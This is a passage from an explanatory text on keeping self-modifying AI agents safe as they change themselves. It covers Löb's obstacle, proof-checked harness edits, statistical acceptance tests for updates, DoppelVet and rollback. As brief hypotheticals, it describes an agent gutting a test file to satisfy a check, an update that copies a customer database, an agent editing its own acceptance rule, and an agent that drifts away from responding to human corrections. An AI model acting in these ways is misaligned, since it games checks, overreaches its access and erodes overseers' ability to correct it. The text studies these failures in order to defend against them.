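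One proof also covers later rewrites, because the expected utility of switching counts everything that happens afterwards, including changes the new version makes to itself. If a rewrite would lead to a disastrous change a month later, its expected utility already includes the damage. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the current one.

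The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system with arithmetic and mechanically checkable proofs leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, time is a tighter limit. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its assumed probability. If there are ten equally likely instructions, each program of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10^20. The search then takes roughly 10^20 steps to run one step of that program, which is about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second.

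Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. This is unconvincing, because developers routinely accept changes on weaker evidence. Two later systems named after the Gödel machine don't require proof either. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark scores, and the Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical tests.

### The problem of self-trust

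A new version will make decisions that the old one can't foresee, so the old version needs a general reason to expect them to be good. If the old version acts only on proofs, the natural reason is that the new version will too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the old version can't use this reason when both versions use the same proof system. The title refers to agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

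The obstacle comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a proof system that includes arithmetic, and *P* any statement. Löb's theorem says that

if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*

It follows from another of Gödel's results: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves the sentence in quotation marks, and let *T** be *T* with the added assumption that *P* is false. In *T**, it follows that *T* does not prove *P*. But if *T* does not prove *P*, then adding this assumption to *T* causes no contradiction, so *T** is consistent. *T** has now proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Since the assumption that *P* is false leads to a contradiction, *T* proves *P*.

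If *T* proved the general rule that whatever *T* proves is true, it would also prove the case "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent *T* cannot prove the general rule. By the same theorem, it can prove individual cases of the rule only for statements it can already prove, where the rule adds nothing.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show where an agent meets this obstacle. Their agent has a safe fallback action and receives suggestions from a component that it doesn't fully trust. It accepts a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof in *T* that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Suppose the suggestion is to install a successor with a better source of suggestions, the same checking procedure and the same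 *T*, and a fallback no worse than the old one. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either use its fallback or take an action that *T* proves to be at least as good.
2. If it uses its fallback, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes another action, *T* proves that this action is at least as good.
4. Therefore, the action is at least as good.

The last step doesn't follow within *T*. The agent doesn't know what the successor will choose, so it needs the rule "if *T* proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is" for every possible action. With that rule, *T* would prove that every action, even deleting the company's billing records, is at least as good as the fallback. Without it, the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor that seems obviously safe. A designer who reads the same code can take the last step by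 believing that *T*'s theorems are true, but *T* can't prove that they are.

Too much self-trust causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, but it doesn't matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. A coding agent could put off repairing a failing test forever by the same reasoning. An agent that can't assume its successor's proofs are true can't justify waiting this way, so it presses the button. A good solution to the obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

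### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy gives each version a weaker proof system than the last. Let *T*₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. *T*₁ adds the rule that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same rule for *T*₁, and so on. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₆, because no system has to prove its own reliability. But after seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered system allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

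Fallenstein and Soares consider a 2013 result by Fallenstein more promising. It constructs an endless sequence of proof systems in which each can prove that the next is reliable, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. The guarantee covers only statements that a mechanically checkable condition holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*". Comparisons of total future rewards can also take this form if later rewards count for less and everything is computable. The agent still has to change its proof system at every rewrite, and Fallenstein and Soares regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

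An agent can also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to such agents. They also sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. However, small risks accumulate over many rewrites, just as errors do over the steps of a long task. Some problems of self-reference also remain. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

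A fourth approach uses a small checker outside the agent to verify proofs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applied it to an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that could modify its own rules. Each modification needed a proof, checked in Lean, that it was a conservative extension, which roughly means that programs that already worked would keep their results. One accepted change made a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The interpreter can also modify the policy for accepting changes, but only through a similar check one level up.

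Having the checker check each proof when it arrives avoids the self-trust problem, because the checker never has to approve its own future verdicts. But people have to trust the checker, and the guarantee covers only what the policy requires. For example, a conservative extension doesn't break old programs, but it may be useless.

### How far the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is strictly better than continuing with its current code. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects both sides of this comparison. A rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same axioms requires confidence that those axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. Continuing with the current code also means running a Gödel machine. If the axioms were inconsistent, that machine could prove anything, and might by luck prove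 statements that lead it to the best possible behaviour. Since the current machine can't rule this out, it can't show that the rewrite is strictly better.

This casts doubt on how many rewrites the machine would make, but it doesn't refute Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which assumes consistency and concerns only the rewrites that the machine does make. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good, and the machine can't prove that in general.

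Some rewrites avoid this problem. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine is busy with a long setup phase when it could earn the highest possible reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. The proof can use the fact that no behaviour earns more than pressing the lever at every step, whatever the old searcher might have found. The new program doesn't need a proof searcher. The problem is therefore most serious for rewrites whose benefits come from further self-improvement, which are the main reason to want a Gödel machine.

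Today's language-model agents change themselves without requiring proofs, so the obstacle doesn't limit them directly. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expect agents to use it when they need high confidence in the code of a future version.

### What proofs can establish about code today

Finding proofs used to be slow even for experts. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

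Language models can now write long formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that nobody has to trust the model in such cases, even if it invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

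The same approach works for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives the project's size as a billion lines of proof. The properties are narrower than those proved for seL4, a kernel shown to do what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. They show that these programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors, for inputs under 64 MB on a formal model of the processor and operating system. They do not rule out incorrect results, such as a library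 returning the wrong date.

Agent harnesses are also code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into a formal description. This produced 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for errors that depend on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish whether the code is correct. A checked proof covers only the formal description and the specification. The description may differ from the actual code, and the specification may differ from what the developer wants. The Lean-checked regret bound for reflective agents has a similar limit.

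### A provable update and an unprovable one

Suppose the coding agent edits its harness so that it can't finish without running the invoicing tests. The specification could be:

for every possible sequence of model outputs, the harness sends a final message only if the tests have run since the last change to the files

The new harness keeps a marker that starts at "untested". Running the tests sets it to "tested", and any other tool call sets it back to "untested". The harness sends a final message only when the marker is "tested".

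The marker starts as "untested", so the harness can't send the message. If the model runs the tests, the marker becomes "tested", which is accurate because the tests have just run. If the model calls any other tool, the marker returns to "untested", because that tool may have changed a file. Nothing else changes the marker, so it is never "tested" when a file has changed since the last test run. This proof doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it remains valid if a developer retrains or replaces the model.

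The proof assumes that files change only through tool calls other than test runs. A program left running in the background could break this assumption. The agent could also delete every check from the test file and then run it, which would satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose. The proof shows only that the tests run, not that running them leads to better repairs. To prove an improvement, the agent would need a simpler change, such as a faster version of its script for generating test dates. It could prove that the new script gives the same output for every input in fewer steps, which is an improvement if only speed matters.

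Now suppose the agent adds the sentence "Check the customer's contract before choosing a renewal date" to its standing instructions. This may well prevent more mistakes than the harness edit, but the agent has no comparable statement to prove. A proof that the sentence helps would need a formal definition of a good repair and axioms about which bugs users will report and what their contracts will say. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate its token probabilities for a given prompt, but that doesn't provide the definition or the axioms. If the axioms were wrong, a valid proof could still reach a false conclusion.

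The same applies to new weights. A developer could prove that the harness never charges a card without a recorded confirmation, whatever the weights are, because the harness controls the payment tool. But no specification covers whether the retrained model will handle next month's bug reports better than the old one. The developer has to estimate the difference by running both versions on a sample of tasks.

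## Testing an update before keeping it

Testing on a sample of tasks leaves some uncertainty about which version is better. If the old version of the coding agent repairs 70 of 100 billing bugs and the new version repairs 73, the difference may be luck. A statistical acceptance rule keeps a new version only when luck is unlikely to explain its lead.

### Requiring evidence of a gain

Researchers in reinforcement learning developed such rules for policies and called this safe policy improvement. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents an influential method. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the method checks whether a new policy meets a required level of performance using a confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic estimate equal to the measured result minus an allowance for luck.

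Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give a simple version of such a test. Both versions of the agent attempt the same *n* tasks and receive a score between 0 and 1 on each. The pessimistic estimate of the gain is

average gain − √(2·ln(1/*α*)/*n*)

where *α* is the acceptable chance of error. If the update doesn't help, this estimate exceeds zero with probability *α* at most, so the harness keeps the update only when the estimate is above zero.

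Suppose the instruction to check the customer's contract raises the coding agent's average score by 5 points on 1,000 bug reports. With *α* = 5%, the allowance for luck is 7.7 points, so the harness rejects the update. The same gain on 4,000 reports would pass, because the allowance falls to 3.9 points. The harness can therefore reject a good update because the evidence for it is too weak.

The developer has to choose *n* in advance, because checking the estimate after every task and stopping as soon as it is positive would lead to accepting useless updates more often than *α* allows. Wu and colleagues also describe a test that permits early stopping and works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a stake of 1, bets a fixed fraction of the current total on the new version in each task, and accepts the update once the total reaches 1/*α*, or 20 for a 5% error rate. If the update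 doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in twenty.

Some developers use a weaker rule that accepts any update that causes no noticeable loss. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this rule in 2021 for medical prediction software, where small permitted losses can add up to a large one, which they call bio-creep.

### A fixed budget for errors

If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless update, the chance that at least one passes grows with the number of useless updates the agent tests. With 20 useless updates and independent tests, it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's machine required with a statistical test, limits this combined chance over the agent's lifetime.

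The system separates proposing an update from confirming it. While looking for an update, the agent can try any number of variants on development tasks. It then picks one, and the system freezes the current and updated versions of the agent, the scoring rule and the test procedure. The system reserves a share of the error budget before it draws new test tasks and decides whether to keep the update. That share counts as used even if the update fails or the program crashes partway through. The agent can't modify the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget has been used.

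One way to divide a total budget *δ* is to give test number *k* an error rate of

*α*(*k*) = 6*δ*/(*π*²*k*²)

With *δ* = 5%, the first test gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares for an endless series of tests add up to exactly 5%, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals *π*²/6. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't help is at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, which matters because each proposal builds on earlier results. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

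Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that chose settings for numerical integration, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each. When the program kept any update that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one harmful change, compared with none when it used the error budget. But the error budget raised the final score only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and it took about nine times as many evaluations. With a stricter accuracy target, the eight-task check made no mistakes, so the extra testing gained nothing.

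An ordinary 5% test with no shared budget also made no mistakes in this experiment, and it had smaller drawbacks. In a second simulation, it made more mistakes than the budgeted test, but nearly all of them involved accepting updates that had no effect. When most of the available improvements were small, the budgeted test accepted 0.32 useful updates per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test. The improvements missed because of a lifetime guarantee can therefore outweigh the harm it prevents.

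The researchers also used the method to train an image classifier. In the first round, the best of three candidates gained 11.9 points on 25,000 new draws from the test images, and the system adopted it. In the second round, the best candidate gained 0.43 points on the development images used to pick it but lost 0.02 points on new draws, so the system kept the earlier version. Two decisions are too few to confirm an error rate, but the second shows why a candidate should be tested on different images from those used to select it.

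Wu and colleagues prove that, because the error rates shrink, the agent will accept only finitely many updates if the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength. This is a kind of convergence, but it comes from the acceptance rule and doesn't mean that no improvements remain. The theorem's upper bound on the number of updates is far too large to predict when the agent would stop.

### Protecting tasks the agent already solves

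Cai and colleagues measure an update's effect on tasks the agent previously failed separately from its effect on tasks it previously completed. The separate measurements are meant to catch an update that, for example, repairs leap-day renewals but breaks monthly payments.

Let *Z* be the current agent's failure rate. Because its output varies, a task it solves 80% of the time counts 20% towards the failed group and 80% towards the successful one. Let *L* be the amount that the failed group adds to the overall score, and *D* the average size of the change in the successful group, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case, every change in the successful group is a loss, so

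overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)·*D*

The rule has two parts. The measured *L* must be at least *τ*, and the measured *D* must be at most *δ* (here a limit on change, not the error budget). The thresholds must also leave a positive margin after an allowance for measurement error:

Δ = *τ* − *ε_L* − (1 − *Z* + *ε_Z*)·(*δ* + *ε_D*)

where *Z* is now the measured failure rate and each *ε* is the largest likely error in the quantity it belongs to.

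Suppose the coding agent fails 30% of its tasks, *τ* is 0.08 and *δ* is 0.05. An update then has to add 8 points to the overall score by repairing failures, which means repairing about 27% of them. With *ε_L* = 0.02, *ε_Z* = 0.02 and *ε_D* = 0.01,

Δ = 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.06 ≈ 0.017

The margin is positive, so an update that meets both thresholds passes, and its true gain is very likely at least 1.7 points.

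These error sizes are optimistic. Under the paper's formulas, an error of 0.02 in the failure rate makes *ε_D* at least 0.029, which reduces the margin to about 0.003. Measuring the failure rate to within 0.02 with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 tasks.

Random variation also makes *D* look larger than it is. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time and attempts it twice, the two results differ 18% of the time, even though the agent hasn't changed. Running each version several times on every task reduces this error but takes several times as much compute.

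If the error probabilities of all the tests sum to 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the total gain is at least the sum of the accepted updates' margins. Ten updates with a margin of 0.017 each would guarantee a total gain of 17 percentage points. An agent that starts at 70% has only 30 percentage points left to gain, so it can accept at most 17 such updates.

The rule usually stops accepting updates before the agent reaches a perfect score. An update can gain at most what the agent now loses through failures, but to pass, it must gain more than the maximum loss the rule permits on successful tasks. With *δ* = 0.05 and perfect measurement, no update can pass once the agent solves about 95% of its tasks. If measurement errors account for another 2 points, that limit drops to about 93%.

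This ceiling comes from the rule, not from the agent's abilities. Cai and colleagues describe a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for the particular update instead of the largest permitted change. An update that repairs failures and breaks nothing can then pass above the old ceiling, but the remaining gains are smaller and take more runs to confirm. They prove that in the worst case, for a fixed failure rate, the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the distance to a perfect score.

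In an experiment on data-science programming problems, an agent made 288 attempts to improve its harness. Each decision to keep or reject an update was based on 48 tasks, and only two updates passed the test. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the attempts appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. Those percentages are uncertain, but more runs confirmed that one rejected update gained at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks, so the test had rejected at least one good update for lack of evidence.

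### How many tasks a test needs

A developer can estimate the cost before running a test. Suppose both versions attempt the same tasks, each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the versions get different results on a share *d* of the tasks. Only those tasks provide evidence about which version is better. To detect a true gain of *g*, the developer needs about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²·*d*/*g*²

tasks, where *z*₁ depends on the permitted error rate and *z*₂ on the desired chance of detecting the gain. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detection, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842.

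If the old and new versions disagree on 20% of tasks and the new one is 2 percentage points better, then it succeeds where the old one fails on 11% of tasks and fails where the old one succeeds on 9%. Detecting that gain takes 6.18 × 0.2/0.02², or about 3,100 tasks. Detecting a 5-point gain takes only about 500, the size of SWE-bench Verified, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

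Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. With separate samples and success rates of 70% and 72%, each version would need about 6,400 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also recommends comparing results task by task, because matched differences are less uncertain. The simple bound from Wu and colleagues would require about 45,000 tasks for the same 2-point gain because it allows for any pattern of scores, whereas the paired calculation uses the fact that the versions usually agree.

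A shared error budget raises the cost for later tests. These are the figures for a 2-point gain when the budget follows the 1/*k*² schedule:

| Test number | Permitted error rate | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 3,100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3,700 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 9,100 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 14,400 | 2% |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly, but an agent that uses the same number every time soon stops detecting small gains. The developer can screen updates on development tasks first and save the budget for the promising ones, or combine several small updates into one. Combining updates reduces the number of tests, but a bad change can then pass because a good one outweighs it.

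### Reusing a test set

All these calculations assume that the update doesn't depend on the tasks used to judge it. Reusing a test set breaks this assumption, because earlier results influence later updates.

Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes on the same 500 tasks, and each changed version disagrees with the current one on 20% of them. Luck typically moves a measured gain up or down by about 2 points, so the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 3.7 points. If the agent keeps that change and proposes more like it, it is fitting itself to those 500 tasks. Rerunning the tasks removes the luck in individual attempts, but the result still depends on which tasks happen to be in the set.

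Cai and colleagues require new records after every accepted update, because the old records helped to choose the new version and their success and failure labels describe the version it replaced. A billing agent that steadily receives bug reports could meet this requirement, though collecting 3,100 of them might take months.

Some ways of reusing test data are valid. For each test, Wu and colleagues freeze the candidate and then draw a new random sample from a large fixed pool. The agent may know how earlier versions did on every item, as long as it can't predict the next draw. The guarantee covers only average performance on the pool, so an agent that has adapted to the pool can pass a valid test and still do worse on new tasks.

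The developer can also make the allowance for luck large enough to cover every version the agent could ever propose. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that the agent can then use one validation set any number of times. The developer has to fix the set of possible versions and the acceptance thresholds before seeing the data. The allowance grows with the variety of possible versions.

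### When the tasks change

A test on last month's bug reports may not apply to next month's. Cai and colleagues measure a change in the mix of tasks by the share that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so replacing 2% of the tasks can lower the average score by at most 2 points. The guarantee over many updates becomes

total gain ≥ sum of the margins − sum of the changes in the task mix

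If the company starts selling weekly subscriptions and these make up 2% of new tasks, that change alone outweighs a margin of 1.7 points. The update may still have improved performance on the old tasks, but the final score can be lower than the starting score because the work has become harder. Changes in the task mix also affect the score when the agent accepts no update, so a long period without updates can erase gains that the tests had guaranteed.

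An update can change the tasks an agent receives. If the agent becomes good at repairing invoices, users may send it harder ones. Research on performative prediction studies this kind of feedback, which requires another deduction. The developer would have to bound its size before releasing the update, and data from existing users may not show how they will respond. Wu and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods and giving each its own error budget doesn't solve this problem, because each period still needs a valid sample.

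### A good update can be the last one

A successful update doesn't guarantee that the agent can keep improving. Cai and colleagues prove this with two artificial agents and four equally common tasks. Both agents begin by solving only the fourth task. After their first update, they can also solve the first task, which raises their score from 25% to 50%. At that stage, the two agents are identical in everything an evaluator could measure.

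At the next step, one agent finds an update that solves the second task. The other proposes only changes that make no difference, at this step and every later one. No test of the first update could have distinguished the two agents, because they differ only in what later changes to their code will do. The second agent stops improving but doesn't get worse, so the guarantee about accumulated gains still holds.

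An update could also make an agent harder to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less weight. The agent could keep passing tests of its current behaviour while responding less and less to people. The paper proposes testing how strongly an updated agent still reacts to a batch of corrections. For the coding agent, a developer could state that leap-day renewals now move to 28 February and check whether the agent handles new cases differently. This is a position paper with only a small synthetic study, so it doesn't show how common this possible failure is.

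### Limiting what the agent can become

A more flexible agent needs more data to show that it has learned something general. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) illustrate this with a learner that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points. With 20 training points, degree 19 is enough to fit even random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the learner has learned anything general. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit to the training points may get worse at classifying new ones.

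The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. For these polynomials it is *d* + 1. Wang, Dorchen and Jin consider all the predictors an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that learning from a fixed number of examples can be guaranteed, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if this whole set has a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension for each version isn't enough, because the dimension could keep rising from one version to the next.

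Their acceptance rule also has two parts, but these differ from the two parts in Cai and colleagues' rule:

| Rule | First requirement | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | enough gain on failed tasks | little change on successful tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | enough gain on validation data | the new version stays within a fixed limit on capacity |

The rule with a capacity limit doesn't specifically protect tasks the agent already solves, so an update that breaks some of them can still pass if average performance improves. The rule from Cai and colleagues relies on new test data instead of a limit on complexity.

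Under the capacity rule, an update must lower the validation error by more than 2*ε*, where *ε* is roughly √((*K* + ln(1/*α*))/*n*), *K* is the capacity limit, *α* is the permitted chance of error and *n* is the number of validation examples. If the unstated constant in this formula is 1, then *K* = 100 and *n* = 10,000 give *ε* ≈ 0.10, so an update would have to lower the error by more than 20 percentage points.

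Language-model agents are much more flexible than that. Suppose an agent can change only a notes file of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. If each file determines the agent's answers, the VC dimension is at most about 16,600, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible files. The agent satisfies the theorem, but it would need about 1.7 million validation examples to bring *ε* down to 0.10.

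The theorem is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular agent will learn, because it concerns the worst possible distribution of data and real tasks are usually more regular. Its practical lesson is that an agent shouldn't be free to add unlimited notes, tools and special cases while the developer keeps judging it on the same small test set.

The capacity rule also works only if the agent can't weaken it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that an agent that can edit its own acceptance rule needs another rule to approve those edits, and so on. They don't solve this regress. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids it by placing the verifier outside the part the agent may change.

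### Updates that score alike but behave differently

Testing on more tasks doesn't help if the score leaves out something important. Suppose two updated agents fix the same billing bugs in the same number of steps, but one reads a single customer's record while the other copies the whole customer database to a temporary file. An acceptance rule based only on test results and step counts can't distinguish the two updates.

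In *DoppelVet*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran every possible update in six small grid worlds and found harmful updates with harmless-looking scores in four of them. In one world, an agent had to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two of them displaced the sushi.

DoppelVet checks a proposed update by looking for alternatives with exactly the same scores. It chooses the one whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposed update's and runs both from the same starting state. A language model then judges whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It does this twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models can favour whichever option comes first. If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

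Showing the alternative alongside the update improved detection of harmful updates across nine judge models. Judges that saw each update alone would correctly rank a harmful and a safe update from the grid worlds 76% of the time on average, compared with 94% with DoppelVet. In customer-service conversations, the average rose from 68% to 83%. The strongest judges gained almost nothing in the grid worlds. Claude Opus 5 already scored 99.4% there, but it improved from 89.5% to 93.7% on the conversations.

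Duan and colleagues also ran 464 starting programs through ten rounds of updates each. These are the shares that went wrong, in percent:

| Acceptance method | Accepted a harmful update | Became less safe at some point | Less safe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 47.4 | 30.4 | 7.8 |
| Judge sees the update alone | 19.4 | 10.8 | 4.7 |
| Four judges see the update alone | 12.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
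| DoppelVet | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

DoppelVet still accepted about 90% of the safe updates, so it didn't achieve this by rejecting nearly everything.

The evidence for language-model agents is weaker. In the grid worlds, the method could search every possible program, which is impossible for written notes. In the main conversation test, the researchers compared each note with a note-free run they had already checked for safety, a check that a deployed system wouldn't have. When the method had to construct its own alternative notes, 28 pairs had equal scores but different safety results, and it chose the safer note in 17 of them, compared with the 14 expected by chance.

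In new conversations, agents with notes chosen by DoppelVet broke the rules in 34 of 176 cases, compared with 40 under the original rule. The difference was larger in a harder retail test, with 7 violations in 126 conversations compared with 27 for the rejected notes. But that test covered only six pairs of notes, and the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The judge also only compares the two updates with each other, so it may not flag a problem if both copy the customer database.

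### What a rollback can undo

Even a good test misses some bad updates, so the harness should save the agent's whole persistent state before each change. DoppelVet records this state along with the update, the scores and the reasons for accepting it. If monitoring later finds a violation, DoppelVet restores the saved state and repeats the checks before the agent continues.

A complete copy of an agent can restore its notes, prompts, code and weights. If the agent is still training, the copy must also include the optimiser's state, the running quantities used to compute the next weight change. Restoring a partial copy can produce a combination that nobody has tested, such as old instructions with new tools.

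Deleting a bad note leaves in place any notes and tools that the agent based on it. Restoring the version from before the note removes those as well, but it also removes every useful lesson the agent has saved since then, unless the harness has recorded which updates depend on which notes.

If an agent rewrites its memory in place, the earlier version may be unrecoverable. Jarmak recommends keeping an unchangeable record of what happened and storing lessons separately, with links to their sources, so that the harness can rebuild the lessons from the record. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the live data and the recovery data were exposed to the same failure. A warning in the prompt doesn't protect the backup, because the agent can still delete whatever its permissions allow.

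Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent did in the outside world. Restoring the billing agent's code doesn't refund a customer, recall an email or make a leaked address private again. Rollback can even cause new mistakes, because a restored agent with no record of a charge may charge the same card twice. To prevent this, the harness can give each payment a unique identifier and save it before sending the request. A retry then uses the same identifier, so a payment service that supports such identifiers can recognise the duplicate.

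The old version may also be out of date. If the company changed its contracts after the backup, the restored agent will use the old renewal date. The developer therefore has to test the restored version on current tasks too, even though it passed its tests when it was new.
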